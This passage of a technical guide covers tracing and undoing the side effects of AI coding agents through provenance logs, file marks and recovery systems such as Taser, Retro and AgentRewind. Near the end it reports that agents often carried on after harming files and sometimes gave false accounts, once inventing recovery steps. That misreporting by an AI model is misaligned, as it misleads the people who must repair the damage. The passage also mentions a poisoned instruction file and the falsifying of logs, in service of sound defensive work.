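| 15:05 | The new `cat` writes its output to `disk.log` | `disk.log` |
| 15:10 | The script starts a third `cat` for another file | The third `cat` |

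The agent had nothing to do with `disk.conf` or `disk.log`. But once the script is marked, every child it starts later inherits the mark and passes it to whatever that child writes. Without the exit rule, the mark would have stopped at the first `cat` and its output.

The problem could get worse if the parent has already exited, because the child's new parent may be systemd, which starts most services on a Linux machine. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the exit rule can sometimes connect a child to systemd by mistake. If the tracker passed the mark along that connection, every service systemd started afterward would inherit it, and the list would soon be useless.

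Removing the rule isn't safe either. Programs often run a child process and read its output through a pipe. Because Agent-Warden doesn't follow pipes, only the exit rule marks the parent in that case. Following pipes would be better, since the tracker could then mark only the parents that received output.

AgentLoupe, which labels each interaction with the model, limits the spread of labels differently. It starts a new label with each independent prompt and blocks labels from other sessions. In Bao and colleagues' example, a harmless session loads a poisoned `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for coding agents, and would otherwise inherit its label. Blocking that label makes sense when finding out which prompt led to a command, but it could hide damage from an investigator who is measuring the blast radius. If one agent wrote bad instructions and a second agent followed them, the second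 agent's work is part of the blast radius.

### Choosing the rules with CamQuery

While Agent-Warden's four rules are built in, CamQuery, the 2018 system by Pasquier and colleagues, lets an administrator write the rules as a small program. One function determines whether a node passes its label to an outgoing edge, and another determines what happens when the edge reaches the next node. CamQuery processes everything flowing into a node version before anything flowing out of it, so a label can't arrive too late to be passed on.

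CamQuery's main example labels confidential files and gives a warning when the label reaches a network connection. An earlier system did this by searching a stored graph each time a program tried to send something. One search took 21 milliseconds, even with the graph in memory, and the time grew with the graph. CamQuery only checks whether the sender already has the label. The complete example is 39 lines long and lists the kinds of event that pass the label on. An administrator could use such a list to apply something like Taser's policies while the machine is running.

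| | Agent-Warden | CamQuery |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Four, built in | Written by the administrator |
| Shared memory and network connections | Not followed | Followed |
| File marks after a restart | Lost | Kept in extended attributes |
| Blocking an event before it happens | No | Yes, if the rules run in the kernel |
| Measured slowdown | 0.2–3.5% on a synthetic workload | 4% when compiling the Linux kernel, 5% when unpacking it, 15% on a file-heavy benchmark |
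| How it gets its events | eBPF programs | A modified kernel security module |

CamQuery is the more complete tracker, and its tests included real work such as a compilation, but Agent-Warden is easier to add to an existing machine. CamQuery can list items the session didn't affect, because it assumes that information flows both ways between a process and any memory it shares. The slowdowns aren't directly comparable because they were measured with different workloads and kernels.

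CamQuery's overhead grows in proportion to the number of queries it runs at once, so a server with 100 agent sessions shouldn't run a separate query for each. A single query that passes on a different label for each session would probably add less overhead, though a file that several sessions had influenced would need several labels.

### What a later search can still change

A live mark shows whether anything from a particular root has reached a particular file under particular rules, which is a question someone chose in advance. After an incident, the investigator may want to ask a different one.

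The marks may start from the wrong root. If nobody designated the agent's process before the session, there are no marks. If the agent did a day of good work and made one bad edit, the marks cover everything it affected that day, and the investigator can't narrow them to the effects of the one command. Agent-Warden also gives all monitored agents the same yes-or-no mark, so the mark on a file doesn't show which agent affected it or when.

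The rules may have been wrong too. If the exit rule has marked half the machine, an investigator can't tell from the marks alone which ones would remain without it. Hassan and colleagues make a similar objection to CamQuery, which can only run queries written beforehand, while investigators think of new questions as they work.

With a stored log, the investigator can change the root, the rules or the direction of the search and run it again. However, a stored log takes up disk space, gives a slower answer and must be kept long enough. Most machines have enough space. The logs that Gui and colleagues collected from 256 computers came to 145 GB a day, or a little over half a gigabyte per computer, although a busy build server would produce more.

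### Using marks and a log together

The two methods work well together because they start from the same events. CamQuery can apply its rules to events as they happen and store the same events for later analysis. Recording causes most of the slowdown. In tests by Pasquier and colleagues, compiling the Linux kernel took 402 seconds on an ordinary system, 411 with recording, and 417 with recording and marking. A team that already records events can therefore add live marking with little further slowdown.

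For a coding agent, the combination could work like this:

1. Before the session, the agent's launcher registers the main process as a root and gives the session its own label.
2. While the machine runs, the tracker spreads the label under cautious rules and stores file marks on disk. The recorder saves every event, including those of unmarked processes.
3. When someone reports a problem, the investigator reads the list of marked files. This takes seconds and is enough to start warning people.
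4. The investigator then searches the log with a narrower root or better rules to produce the final list.

The live rules should err toward marking too much, because it's easier to remove items later than to add them. If they follow every kind of event that a later search might use, and no marks have been lost, a narrower search can only reach nodes that are already marked. It can skip the rest of the log, which could save a lot of time on a server where the agent did only a small part of the work.

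The log needs to include unmarked processes because the marks may be incomplete. Suppose a restart at midnight erased the mark on `tax.c`, and the backup job then read the file at 02:00 without getting a mark. A full log would include that read, which a log of only marked activity would miss, so the later search would find the archive.

The investigator should check any difference between the two lists. If the search finds a file with no mark, the mark probably disappeared or the tracker doesn't follow that kind of event, and the file should stay on the list. If a file has a mark but the search doesn't find it, a broad live rule may be the reason. The investigator should still check the log for a gap before removing the file, because a missing read event would produce the same result.

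## Testing how complete and how precise the answer is

Live marks and a later search use the same events, so comparing their lists can't reveal an event the machine never recorded. To measure how much a search misses or wrongly includes, a team needs a session whose effects it already knows.

### A test with a known answer

The easiest way to get such a session is to replace the model with a script that issues a fixed series of tool calls through the agent's usual launcher. The session then does the same thing every time, and the test still covers the step of finding the session root. Each part of the script should test something that could go wrong:

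| What happens in the test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| `sed` edits `tax.c`, and a build service that was already running compiles it | Renames, and programs the agent didn't start |
| The session adds a scheduled job, then exits | Effects after the session ends |
| A program changes a file through a memory mapping | Changes without a write call |
| Two programs share a value through memory, and one saves it | Influence that doesn't pass through a file |
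| A program sends a file to a second test machine | Matching sends with receives |
| An editor reads `tax.c` before the edit and saves `notes.md` after it | Wrong items from ignoring time |
| The build service later compiles an unrelated project | Wrong items from a long-running process |

The machine should also run unrelated work during the test, such as another developer's builds, a backup and a second agent session under the same account. On an otherwise idle machine, almost every change comes from the session, so even a search that fails to separate the session's changes from others would look precise.

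The script's author can list most of the true descendants in advance, but programs also write unexpected caches and logs. To catch those, the team can start the machine from the same saved image three times, once with the session and twice without it, and compare the files afterward. If a file is the same in the two runs without the session but different in the run with it, the session probably influenced it. If a file differs in all three runs, someone has to check it by hand, because the difference may just be a timestamp. Processes leave nothing to compare, so the test programs should report their own process IDs.

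The team then runs the search and counts the errors by type. The results might look like this:

| Kind of item | True descendants | Listed | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files the session's own processes wrote | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Files other programs wrote | 10 | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Processes | 14 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Files changed through memory mappings | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Items on the second machine | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
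| Total | 40 | 47 | 11 | 4 |

Precision is 77% (36 of 47) and recall is 90% (36 of 40). Despite the high recall, the search missed both files changed through memory mappings, and it would probably miss such files in a real session too. Most of the files wrongly included would probably come from the build service. If so, splitting that service by job would improve precision.

Some failures happen only occasionally, so the team should repeat the test, including at the machine's busiest times. A system that fails 9.5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 30 tests in a row (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the team changes its rules after seeing the results, it should measure the new rules on a different script, because they may work only on the original one.

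### Two checks on real sessions

A real agent does things that nobody planned, so there is no list of right answers. Two cheap checks can still find errors.

#### Comparing snapshots

The team records a hash of every file before and after the session. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a changed file will almost certainly have a different one. The team then looks at the changed files that the search didn't list.

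Suppose 230 files changed and the search listed 41 of them. The other 189 aren't necessarily errors, because they include other users' changes. If the log shows that unmarked processes wrote 183 of them, those are probably other people's work, though a missing link could also have left a process unmarked. If the log has no write event for the remaining six, the recorder missed something regardless of who changed them, so those six should be examined first.

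The comparison can also show that a listed file's contents haven't changed and so don't need to be restored, although its permissions may still need checking.

The time of the second snapshot affects which changes it shows. In the payroll case, a snapshot at 14:05 would show only the change to `tax.c`. One at 09:00 the next day would also show the new payroll program and any unrelated changes made overnight. Neither would show a file created and deleted between snapshots, or data that a program sent elsewhere. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, also warn that an attacker can act between two snapshots and leave no trace in either.

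#### Reviewing a sample

To estimate precision, a reviewer can pick listed items at random, follow each one's `reached_by` records back to the root, and decide whether the session influenced it. If it influenced 80 of 100 sampled items, the precision of the whole list is probably between 71% and 87%.

A simple random sample can miss the most important items. In the earlier example of 12,418 items, 9,600 were files from one installed package and only 8 didn't belong to any group. A random sample of 100 would have about a 6% chance of including even one of those 8. Checking all the ungrouped items and sampling each large group separately is better.

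This review can't find missing items because it covers only what the search listed. The reviewer could also sample the unlisted files from the snapshot comparison, but would rely on the same log as the search. If the log has no record of a program reading the agent's file, the reviewer may miss the connection too.

### Why descendants go missing

Most causes of missing items leave some sign:

| Cause | How it shows itself |
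|---|---|
| The recorder dropped events | A loss counter above zero, or gaps in the events' sequence numbers |
| Logging started late | Processes with no recorded start, and writes to files with no recorded open |
| A program used a memory mapping | A changed file with a mapping call but no write |
| A program used io_uring | A process that sets up io_uring and then seems to do very little reading or writing |
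| Programs shared memory | The agent's text in a file whose writer has no recorded link to the session |
| Clocks disagreed | A message that seems to arrive before it was sent |
| Data went to a remote service | A send with no matching receive |

#### Dropped events

A recorder that can't keep up with a busy machine may discard events. Houssel and colleagues measured this loss by running jobs with a known number of events, such as starting a program 50,000 times, and counting how many appeared in the log. A team can do the same in its own test. If a script starts 50,000 processes and the log contains 49,000, the recorder lost 2% of them.

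The table compares their results with those from 2024 by Sekar, Kimm and Aich, in *eAudit*. Both teams used demanding benchmarks.

| Recorder | Loss found by Sekar and colleagues | Loss found by Houssel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | None | None |
| CamFlow | About 66% on a file benchmark | 95–96% on file and network benchmarks, none when starting processes |
| ProvBPF | About 98% on a file benchmark | 90–100% in most tests of the four tools that build graphs |
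| auditd, the standard Linux audit service | None, but jobs ran 5–8 times slower | Not tested alone |
| SPADE, which builds graphs from auditd's records | Not tested | 91–99% |

Sekar's team developed eAudit, so its perfect score in the 2026 tests is important independent support. eAudit avoids losing events partly because it saves them as a plain stream without building the graph. That suits forward tracking, since the investigator can build the graph after the incident.

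The results for auditd and SPADE seem to conflict. Sekar's team tried all the performance settings and used the best ones, while Houssel's team kept the defaults. SPADE also does its own processing. Either difference could explain the losses, so a team using auditd should measure losses on its own setup.

These rates are probably much worse than in typical agent work. Sysdig, a widely used monitoring tool, lost over 95% of events in Sekar's most demanding tests but almost none while compiling the Linux kernel, a task that makes fewer system calls. A coding agent that mostly compiles and tests software may be closer to the kernel compilation.

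Even small losses compound along a chain. If a recorder loses a share *p* of events at random, and each step depends on one event, a chain of *k* steps survives with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In the ten-event log, `app.bin` is four steps from the agent, so the chance of finding it would be 66% with a 10% loss and about 1 in 160,000 with a 95% loss. Real chains often do better because programs read and write files in many pieces, so several events can record the same step. But losses also come in bursts, and a burst could remove all of those events.

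Some recorders report lost events. Linux Audit's *Tuning auditd* explains that the command `auditctl -s` shows how many events auditd has lost. But according to *WOOTdroid* (2026), tracers based on Linux's ftrace system can silently overwrite older events when their buffers fill up.

Falco's developers suggest monitoring fewer kinds of system call if events are being lost. That may be fine for detecting attacks, but leaving out file reads would remove the link between `tax.c` and the build service.

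#### Logging that started late

A process refers to an open file by a number called a file descriptor. If the backup job opened its archive before logging began, the log may show only that the job wrote to descriptor 5. The recorder can avoid this problem by listing all running processes and their open files when it starts. If it didn't, the investigator may be able to list the job's open files while the job is still running.

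Recorders can also count events that they can't connect to an earlier one. *uringscope* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a monitor for io_uring that reports completed requests with no recorded beginning as "untracked". A high count may mean that the monitor started late or ran out of space.

#### Reads and writes that bypass the log

With io_uring, a program puts its requests in memory it shares with the kernel. It can submit many requests with one system call, and in one mode it makes no system calls to submit them. A system-call log may therefore contain the setup calls but none of the reads and writes.

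The kernel has about eighteen monitoring points that show io_uring requests, but their names and formats change between versions. Chowdhury's tool handles those changes and can record every request, but it is designed to diagnose slow storage, so an investigator would probably have to work out which file each request involved. Docker blocks io_uring by default, so an agent in an ordinary Docker container is unlikely to use it, although a database outside the container might.

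Influence through shared memory is harder to notice because every changed file may have a write event. One program reads the agent's file and puts a value from it in shared memory, and another program saves that value with an ordinary write. Searching the disk for the agent's wrong tax rate might find the saved copy, unless a program has compiled or compressed it.

Houssel and colleagues found that none of the tools they studied checked whether the events it records are enough to build a complete graph. An earlier analysis of Linux 4.3 found that the kernel's security hooks, which several recorders rely on, missed some uses of pipes and shared memory. Newer kernels have fixed only some of these gaps.

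A hostile program can also falsify the log. If the recorder copies a filename when a system call begins, the program may be able to change the name before the kernel uses it, so that the log shows a harmless file instead of the real one. This attack is much harder when the recorder reads the name after the kernel has made its own copy.

#### Clock differences

Suppose the archive server's clock is two minutes slow. The backup job sends its copy at 02:00, but the server's log records the copy arriving at 01:58 and the archive being written five seconds later. A search that puts both logs on one timeline would mark the server as affected at 02:00 and skip the write because it appears to have happened earlier. The investigator can detect this problem by looking for messages that seem to arrive before they were sent. Sending test messages in both directions makes the check more reliable, because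 a server clock that was two minutes fast would only make messages to the server look slow.

### Following data to a remote service

A forward search has to stop when data reaches a service whose machines the team doesn't control. The investigator should list every such connection, because the session's effects may continue on the other side. With the frontier loop's tables, this query produces the list:

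```sql
SELECT p.name AS process, s.name AS destination,
       MIN(e.start_time) AS first_sent, COUNT(*) AS sends
FROM marks m
JOIN events e ON e.source = m.node AND e.end_time > m.marked_at
JOIN nodes p ON p.id = e.source
JOIN nodes s ON s.id = e.target AND s.kind = 'socket'
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM events r
    JOIN nodes q ON q.id = r.target
    WHERE r.source = s.id AND q.host <> p.host)
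GROUP BY p.name, s.name
ORDER BY first_sent;
```

The query finds data that marked processes sent but no other recorded machine received. It also returns connections within the same machine, which the investigator can remove by address. If the log includes the amount of data sent, adding that amount to the results makes large uploads easier to spot.

Suppose the payroll agent also pushed its change to a code-hosting service. The local log shows that `git` contacted the service at 14:04, but it probably can't show what was in the encrypted message. The investigator has to continue in the service's own log:

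1. **Find the request.** As Wong and Chen note, an exact request identifier that appears in both logs can connect the two sides. For a push, the commit ID also works. Without either, the investigator has to match the account, address and time, which may leave several candidates if agents share an account.
2. **List what the request changed.** In this case, it is a branch in the payroll project.
3. **Look for later actions that used the change.** The service may have built the new code and published a package.
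4. **Return to local logs where possible.** If a company laptop downloaded the package the next morning, the investigator can start another forward search there from the process and time of the download.

If the service has no log or its operator won't share it, the connection should stay on the list as unresolved. A long session will also have many connections to the company that runs the model. The investigator can usually group these into one line, but should check them if the agent read passwords or private data.

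### What published tests measure

Most published tests measure whether a system found the known steps of an attack. Shao and colleagues, for example, report that ProGQL's graphs preserved every attack step. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) measures the share of known signs of an attack that a system recovers. By that standard, a search could get a perfect score for the payroll mistake by finding the agent, `sed` and `tax.c`, even if it missed the archive.

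#### The DARPA data

Many of these tests use data from DARPA's Transparent Computing program, which staged attacks on monitored machines. *Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), a survey, notes that DARPA published the data without labels and didn't guarantee it was correct. *ORCHID* (2024) explains that DARPA described the attacks in words, so researchers have had to decide for themselves which processes and files were involved.

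*Orthrus* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this. One method, which an earlier detection system used, is essentially a forward search that labels the attack's source and all its descendants as malicious. Jiang's team instead checked DARPA's descriptions against the data by hand to find the nodes directly involved in each attack.

| Dataset | All nodes | Source and all descendants | Attack nodes found by hand |
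|---|---|---|---|
| E3-CADETS | 268,153 | 2,062 | 68 |
| E3-THEIA | 699,295 | 35,794 | 118 |
| E3-CLEARSCOPE | 111,394 | 2,750 | 41 |
| E5-CADETS | 3,111,378 | 401,065 | 123 |
| E5-THEIA | 747,452 | 9,374 | 69 |
| E5-CLEARSCOPE | 150,725 | 1,020 | 51 |

The attack nodes aren't the right answer for a blast radius, because someone has to clean up a backup of a file that the attacker changed even if the backup isn't part of the attack. A forward search scored against the attack nodes would have a precision of at most 5%, and only 0.03% on E5-CADETS.

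The list of all descendants is also inaccurate because it includes a process's normal activity after an attacker takes it over, as two of the Orthrus researchers point out in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025). For E5-CADETS, the attack could have affected anywhere from about a hundred to several hundred thousand nodes.

Orthrus is designed to improve "quality of attribution", which means reducing the work an analyst must do to understand an attack and dismiss false alarms. Bilot and Pasquier argue that a detector should notice every attack and keep false alarms low, even if it misses some of the nodes involved. That makes sense for an alarm, because one correct node can start an investigation, but someone undoing an agent's mistake needs to find every node involved.

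There are also doubts about the data. Bilot and Pasquier cite research showing that the ordinary activity in DARPA's data is artificial and the attacks are unusually conspicuous. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) leaves out the E5 datasets because the researchers found no public audit of the datasets' labels. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) report that DARPA's related OpTC dataset also has errors and imprecise official labels.

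#### When precision means something else

Even a very high reported precision may be a poor guide to how many items on a list are correct. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined 994 alarms from a detector called ThreaTrace. Only seven were on nodes marked malicious in ThreaTrace's own labels, a precision of 0.7%. The published scoring method counted labeled nodes within two steps of an alarm as detected and ignored false alarms within two steps of a labeled node. It gave a precision of 93.8% for the same 994 alarms.

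Someone checking a blast radius has to open the files on the list, so a file that is only near an affected one shouldn't count as correct. Before relying on a published figure, a team should check whether it counts only the affected items as correct or also their neighbors.

#### Evidence from agent sessions

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the precision of forward tracking on AI agents' sessions against a full list of the sessions' side effects. Cui and colleagues tested whether Agent-Warden could recover one planned chain, and Wong and Chen tested links between commands and processes. Neither test shows how many files forward tracking would wrongly include or miss after an ordinary coding session.

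The closest evidence is still Taser's error counts from 2005, but its test scenarios mostly lacked the indirect damage that an agent's change can cause through builds and backups.

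## Using the list to contain and undo the damage

Some items on the list need restoring, some need rebuilding, and many need no repair. The list alone doesn't show which, because an item is listed if the session merely could have influenced it. The investigator first has to stop the damage from spreading, then work out what happened to each item.

### Stopping what is still running

The investigator should first deal with marked processes that are still running, because they can add to the list while someone is reading it. The investigator should pause those the session started rather than kill them. A paused process can't write files or start other programs, but its memory and open files stay available for inspection. On Linux, freezing the session's control group pauses everything in it at once, including processes that have detached from the terminal.

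A service that only read a marked file needs gentler treatment. The payroll build service also does other people's work, and it may still have the old text of `tax.c` in memory. The investigator can suspend its jobs, repair `tax.c` and then restart the service. Restarting it before the repair would make it read the wrong rate again.

Scheduled jobs can do damage later even if nothing is running now. The investigator should disable any job that the session added and pause the nightly backup. Otherwise the backup will copy the wrong rate again, and if it keeps only a few archives, it may delete the last good one.

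The research system Taser assumes that nobody changes any files during repair. Retro, another research system, can rerun parts of a program to check whether a change mattered. It has the administrator reboot the machine before repair, which discards everything in memory. Anyone who reboots should first save the evidence, including live marks like Agent-Warden's, which are lost at a reboot.

### Sorting the items

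For each file, the investigator needs to know whether the session created, changed or deleted it, or only influenced a program that did. Deleted files no longer appear on the disk, so the investigator has to identify them from the event log.

An investigator also needs to know whether the damage is still there. If someone has already rebuilt a program from correct source code, the program needs no repair, although copies of the faulty version may remain. *Intrusion Analysis and Recovery* (Farhadi, 2005) describes tables that make such checks easier. They store each property of a file, such as its owner, with the period when it applied, so an investigator can look up the file's state just before the session.

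Suppose that in the ten-event example the shell and the backup program have exited, the build service is still running, and nobody has replaced any files.

| Item | What happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| S | The agent started it | Nothing, because it has exited |
| `utils.py` | The session changed it | Restore the version from before t3 |
| L | The session wrote to it | Save a copy as evidence, then remove the agent's lines |
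| B | It read the agent's text | Restart it after restoring `utils.py` |
| `app.bin` | B built it from the agent's text | Rebuild it |
| K | It read L | Nothing, because it has exited |
| `archive.tar` | K wrote it after reading L | Review it for anything harmful or secret |
| `other.bin` | B wrote it for another project | Check it with a test build, then leave it alone |

The order of repairs also matters, because rebuilding `app.bin` before restoring `utils.py` would produce the same faulty program. Repairing items in order of marking time usually fixes an item's inputs before the item itself.

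Some effects have no earlier version to restore. If the payroll program has already sent wrong payslips, the company has to issue corrections. If the session sent a password to another service, someone has to change the password.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines how often agents' damage can be undone, using 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of these reports, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In those 207, 44% of the harmful operations were writes, 39% were deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 31% of cases were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort to reverse, and 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

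The damage was outside the project folder in 42% of the cases, so checking only the project would miss it. The agent is also often unreliable about what needs repair. In 68% of the reports that described its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account, in one case inventing recovery steps.

People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a wrong number in a source file, so these figures probably overstate how common sudden, obvious losses are. Where the timing was known, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, but the payroll developer did not.

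### Why reverting everything is unsafe

The simplest repair is to return every listed file to its state before the session. This destroys good work, because it reverts false dependencies such as `other.bin` and discards anything people have added to the marked files since.

Suppose the developer opens `tax.c` the next morning and adds a new tax allowance without noticing the wrong rate. The file belongs on the list, but restoring the previous day's version would remove the allowance, so someone has to correct the rate and keep the new code.

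### Taser's selective redo

Taser's repair step needs a snapshot of the file system from before the incident, the list of marked files and the event log. Goel and colleagues describe a simple method that starts from the snapshot and replays every legitimate change since then, which is slow because most files are undamaged. Their selective redo starts from the current files and repairs only the marked ones.

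Taser repairs each file's name, attributes and content separately. The log records the full name or attributes after every change, so Taser only has to reapply the last legitimate version. But it doesn't record the full content after every write, so Taser takes the content from the snapshot and replays the legitimate writes up to the first marked one.

For example, suppose the snapshot dates from Sunday, a developer edits a file on Monday and an agent writes to it on Tuesday. Taser starts with Sunday's version and replays Monday's edit, but not the agent's write. Copying the file from the snapshot would have lost Monday's work.

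In Goel and colleagues' tests, this repair took less than a minute on average, even a week after the incident. Finding the marked files took about four minutes after one day and about an hour after one week.

#### When someone has worked on a marked file

If the developer edits the file again on Wednesday, the result depends on Taser's dependency policy. Under a policy that follows reads of file content, Taser marks the developer's editor when it opens the file. It then treats Wednesday's edit as part of the damage and discards the developer's work without reporting a conflict. Under NoIANC, which ignores those reads, Taser treats the edit as legitimate and reports that it conflicts with the agent's change.

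Taser distinguishes eight kinds of conflict:

| Conflict | What someone did after the attack | What Taser does |
|---|---|---|
| Name-create | Renamed a file that the attacker had created or renamed | Keeps the new name |
| Name-remove | Deleted a file or folder whose name the attacker had changed | Brings it back with `.removed` added to its name |
| Name-access | Edited a file that the attacker had named, or worked in a folder that the attacker had created | Keeps it with `.nonexistent` added to its name |
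| Name-recreate | Made a new file to replace one that the attacker had deleted | Brings back the old file with a version number |
| Content-access | Edited a file after the attacker had changed its content | Leaves it for a person to fix |
| Content-remove | Deleted a file after the attacker had changed its content | Brings it back with `.removed` added to its name |
| Attribute-access | Used a file after the attacker had changed its owner or permissions | Applies the last legitimate settings |
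| Attribute-remove | Deleted such a file | Brings it back with `.removed` and legitimate settings |

Most of these rules keep both versions under different names, which avoids choosing between them. That doesn't work for conflicts over a file's content, because Taser can't determine which lines to combine. These conflicts are also the most likely kind after a coding agent's mistake, since people and agents often edit the same source files.

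#### A case with two conflicts

In one of Taser's test scenarios, a developer kept a source file at `src/project.c` and two header files, `p1.h` and `p2.h`, in a folder called `hfiles`. An attacker deleted `project.c` and `p2.h`. The developer noticed that `project.c` was missing and copied an old backup into its place. The developer then moved `p1.h` into `src`, deleted the `hfiles` folder and told the administrator.

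Returning the whole machine to its earlier state would have recovered the two deleted files but undone the developer's reorganization. Taser kept the developer's changes and handled the two conflicts like this:

- **The deleted folder:** The developer had deleted `hfiles` on purpose, but `p2.h` belonged there. Taser brought the folder back with the ending `.removed`, which is a name-remove conflict.
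- **The replaced file:** The developer's copy of `project.c` stayed where it was. Taser restored the deleted original beside it with a version number, which is a name-recreate conflict.

The developer still had to compare the two versions of `project.c`, since the backup might have lacked recent work. But nothing was lost, and a day after the attack all three policies tested gave the right result.

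### Rerunning affected work with Retro

Taser can only return a file to an earlier state. If it reverts `app.bin`, the team gets the previous build, which also lacks any legitimate changes made since. Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, took a different approach with Retro in 2010. Retro undoes the harmful action and then reruns the legitimate work that depended on it:

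1. The administrator chooses the action to undo, and Retro replaces it with one that does nothing.
2. Retro rolls back the files that the action changed and replays the other writes to them.
3. It goes through the later actions that used those files, in time order. If an action's input is effectively the same as before, Retro doesn't rerun the action.
4. If the input is different, Retro reruns the action and checks whatever used the new output.

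In the ten-event example, the administrator could tell Retro to undo the start of the shell, S. Retro would replace S with a program that does nothing, so `utils.py` would keep its original text and L would lose the agent's output. The build service and the backup program would now read different data, so Retro would rerun them, producing a correct `app.bin` and an archive without the agent's output. The build service would write the same data to `other.bin` as before, so Retro would leave that file alone.

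Searching the log can't establish this conclusion, because the log records only that the build service read `utils.py` and later wrote `other.bin`. Rerunning the work shows what the service would have written without the agent's edit.

The benefit is larger when the unchanged result comes early in a chain. If the agent had changed only a comment in `utils.py`, the compiler might produce an identical `app.bin`. Retro would then not need to rerun the programs that used `app.bin`, however many there were.

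Retro can also rerun only part of a job. In one test, an attacker added a line to `texi2pdf`, a script that people use to make documents, so that it also started a malicious program. Retro restored the script and reran it for each person who had used it. The restored script started the document programs exactly as before, so Retro didn't rerun those. The script no longer started the malicious program, so Retro undid that program's effects.

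#### Results on ten attacks

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on two real attacks they had recorded, two attacks they designed to be difficult, and Taser's six scenarios. They report that Retro repaired all ten without missing any damage or undoing legitimate work. For the first four, they also measured how much Retro would have had to repair if it had not compared inputs.

| Attack | Files repaired | Files repaired without comparing inputs | Questions for the administrator |
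|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker changes the main password | 4 | 274 | 1 |
| Attacker erases log entries | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Attacker adds an account and alters `texi2pdf` | 75 | 300 | 1 |
| Attacker replaces the login program | 303 | 303 | 3 |

Comparing inputs helped a lot in two cases and not at all in the other two. When the attacker replaced the login program, every later login actually depended on it.

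Although that case counts as repaired, Retro couldn't repeat the users' encrypted connections, so the administrator had to redo each login session by hand. Kim and colleagues accept that this would be impractical on a real system. In another case, the user had to either repeat some web browsing or ignore its effects. The paper counts six attacks that needed no help from a person, but its detailed results list a question for one of those six, so five is probably the fairer number.

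#### What rerunning costs

Retro has to record enough detail to repeat each action, which makes it expensive while nothing is wrong.

| Workload | Slowdown | Slowdown with a second processor core | Log per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website for submitting papers | 35% | About 2% | 4 GB |
| Continuous builds of the Linux kernel | 89% | 19% | 100–150 GB |
| Web server at full load | 127% | 33% | 100–150 GB |

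A server that builds software all day is closest to the second row. Kim and colleagues calculated that a 2 TB disk would hold about two weeks of logs at the highest rate, so Retro couldn't undo a mistake that someone noticed a month later.

The repair itself can be quick. Undoing one small change to a log file took 0.3 seconds on a nearly empty log and 4.7 seconds on a log 10,000 times larger.

Rerunning a command doesn't always repeat what it did. In the `texi2pdf` attack, the attacker created a user account, and the administrator later created one for a user called Alice. With the attacker's account gone, rerunning the administrator's command would have given Alice a different user number, and Retro would have had to rerun her whole session. The researchers had to add a special rule that tries the original number first.

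AI agents make rerunning much harder. If a second agent had read the changed `utils.py`, rerunning its session would mean calling the model again, and the model might write different code. Long-running services are also hard to rerun because Retro can restart a process only from its beginning. A compiler that starts afresh for each job would be easier to rerun than a build service that has been up for weeks.

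Teams without Retro can still get part of the benefit from test builds like the one for `other.bin`.

### Returning the workspace to a checkpoint

A simpler option is to save the agent's whole working folder regularly and restore an earlier version. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this so that an agent can recover from its own mistakes in the middle of a task. It saves the folder and the agent's conversation at each step. To return to a checkpoint, it removes files created since then, restores any that were deleted and reverses changes to the rest. It also gives the agent a note about what went wrong.

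This needs no dependency graph. In the researchers' tests on 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 87.8% of the time with AgentRewind and 62.2% of the time when it had to continue from its mistakes. Restoring the conversation without the files reduced success to 43.9%, worse than not going back at all. A conversation that no longer matches the files may confuse an agent more than a record of its own mistakes does.

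The choice of checkpoint affects how much correct work is lost when a mistake is undone. In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and then make a catalog of image files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. The agent repaired the library correctly but ran the catalog program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files. AgentRewind went back to just before the catalog step, kept the repairs and finished the task. Another method returned to the beginning each time, which also erased the repairs, and it never met all the requirements in 26 restarts.

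The main problem for someone investigating an incident the next day is that a checkpoint doesn't distinguish the agent's changes from other people's. The table compares the three methods on the ten-event example. It assumes that `archive.tar` is outside the working folder, the other files are inside it, and Taser's policy follows reads of file content.

| File | Taser | Retro | Checkpoint from before the session |
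|---|---|---|---|
| `utils.py` | Restores it | Restores it | Restores it |
| `app.bin` | Returns to the old build | Rebuilds it | Returns to the old build |
| `other.bin` | Wrongly returns to the old build | Keeps it | Wrongly returns to the old build |
| `archive.tar` | Returns to the old version, if any | Makes it again | Leaves it as it is |
| `notes.md` | Keeps it | Keeps it | Wrongly discards the editor's changes |

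AgentRewind can't undo network requests or changes outside the working folder. It also leaves some things inside the folder alone, including files that contain passwords. If the folder is itself a Git repository, the agent's commits stay in the history even though the files go back to their earlier versions. Someone could then bring the mistake back by checking out the latest commit.

A checkpoint is a good choice if the agent worked alone in a folder and someone catches the mistake before anything else reads the files. In the payroll case, that means before 14:10.

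### Holding changes back until someone reviews them

Zhong and colleagues' own system, YoloFS, gives the user more time to catch a mistake. It sits between the agent and the real file system and stores the agent's changes in a separate area. The agent sees its changes, but the real files stay the same until the user reviews and accepts the changes. The agent also needs the user's permission to access certain files, because reading a secret can't be undone.

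In the payroll case, the build service would have kept reading the old `tax.c` until the developer accepted the change. If the developer had spotted the wrong rate during the review, nothing else would have needed repair, but if they had missed it, the damage would have spread as before once they accepted the change.

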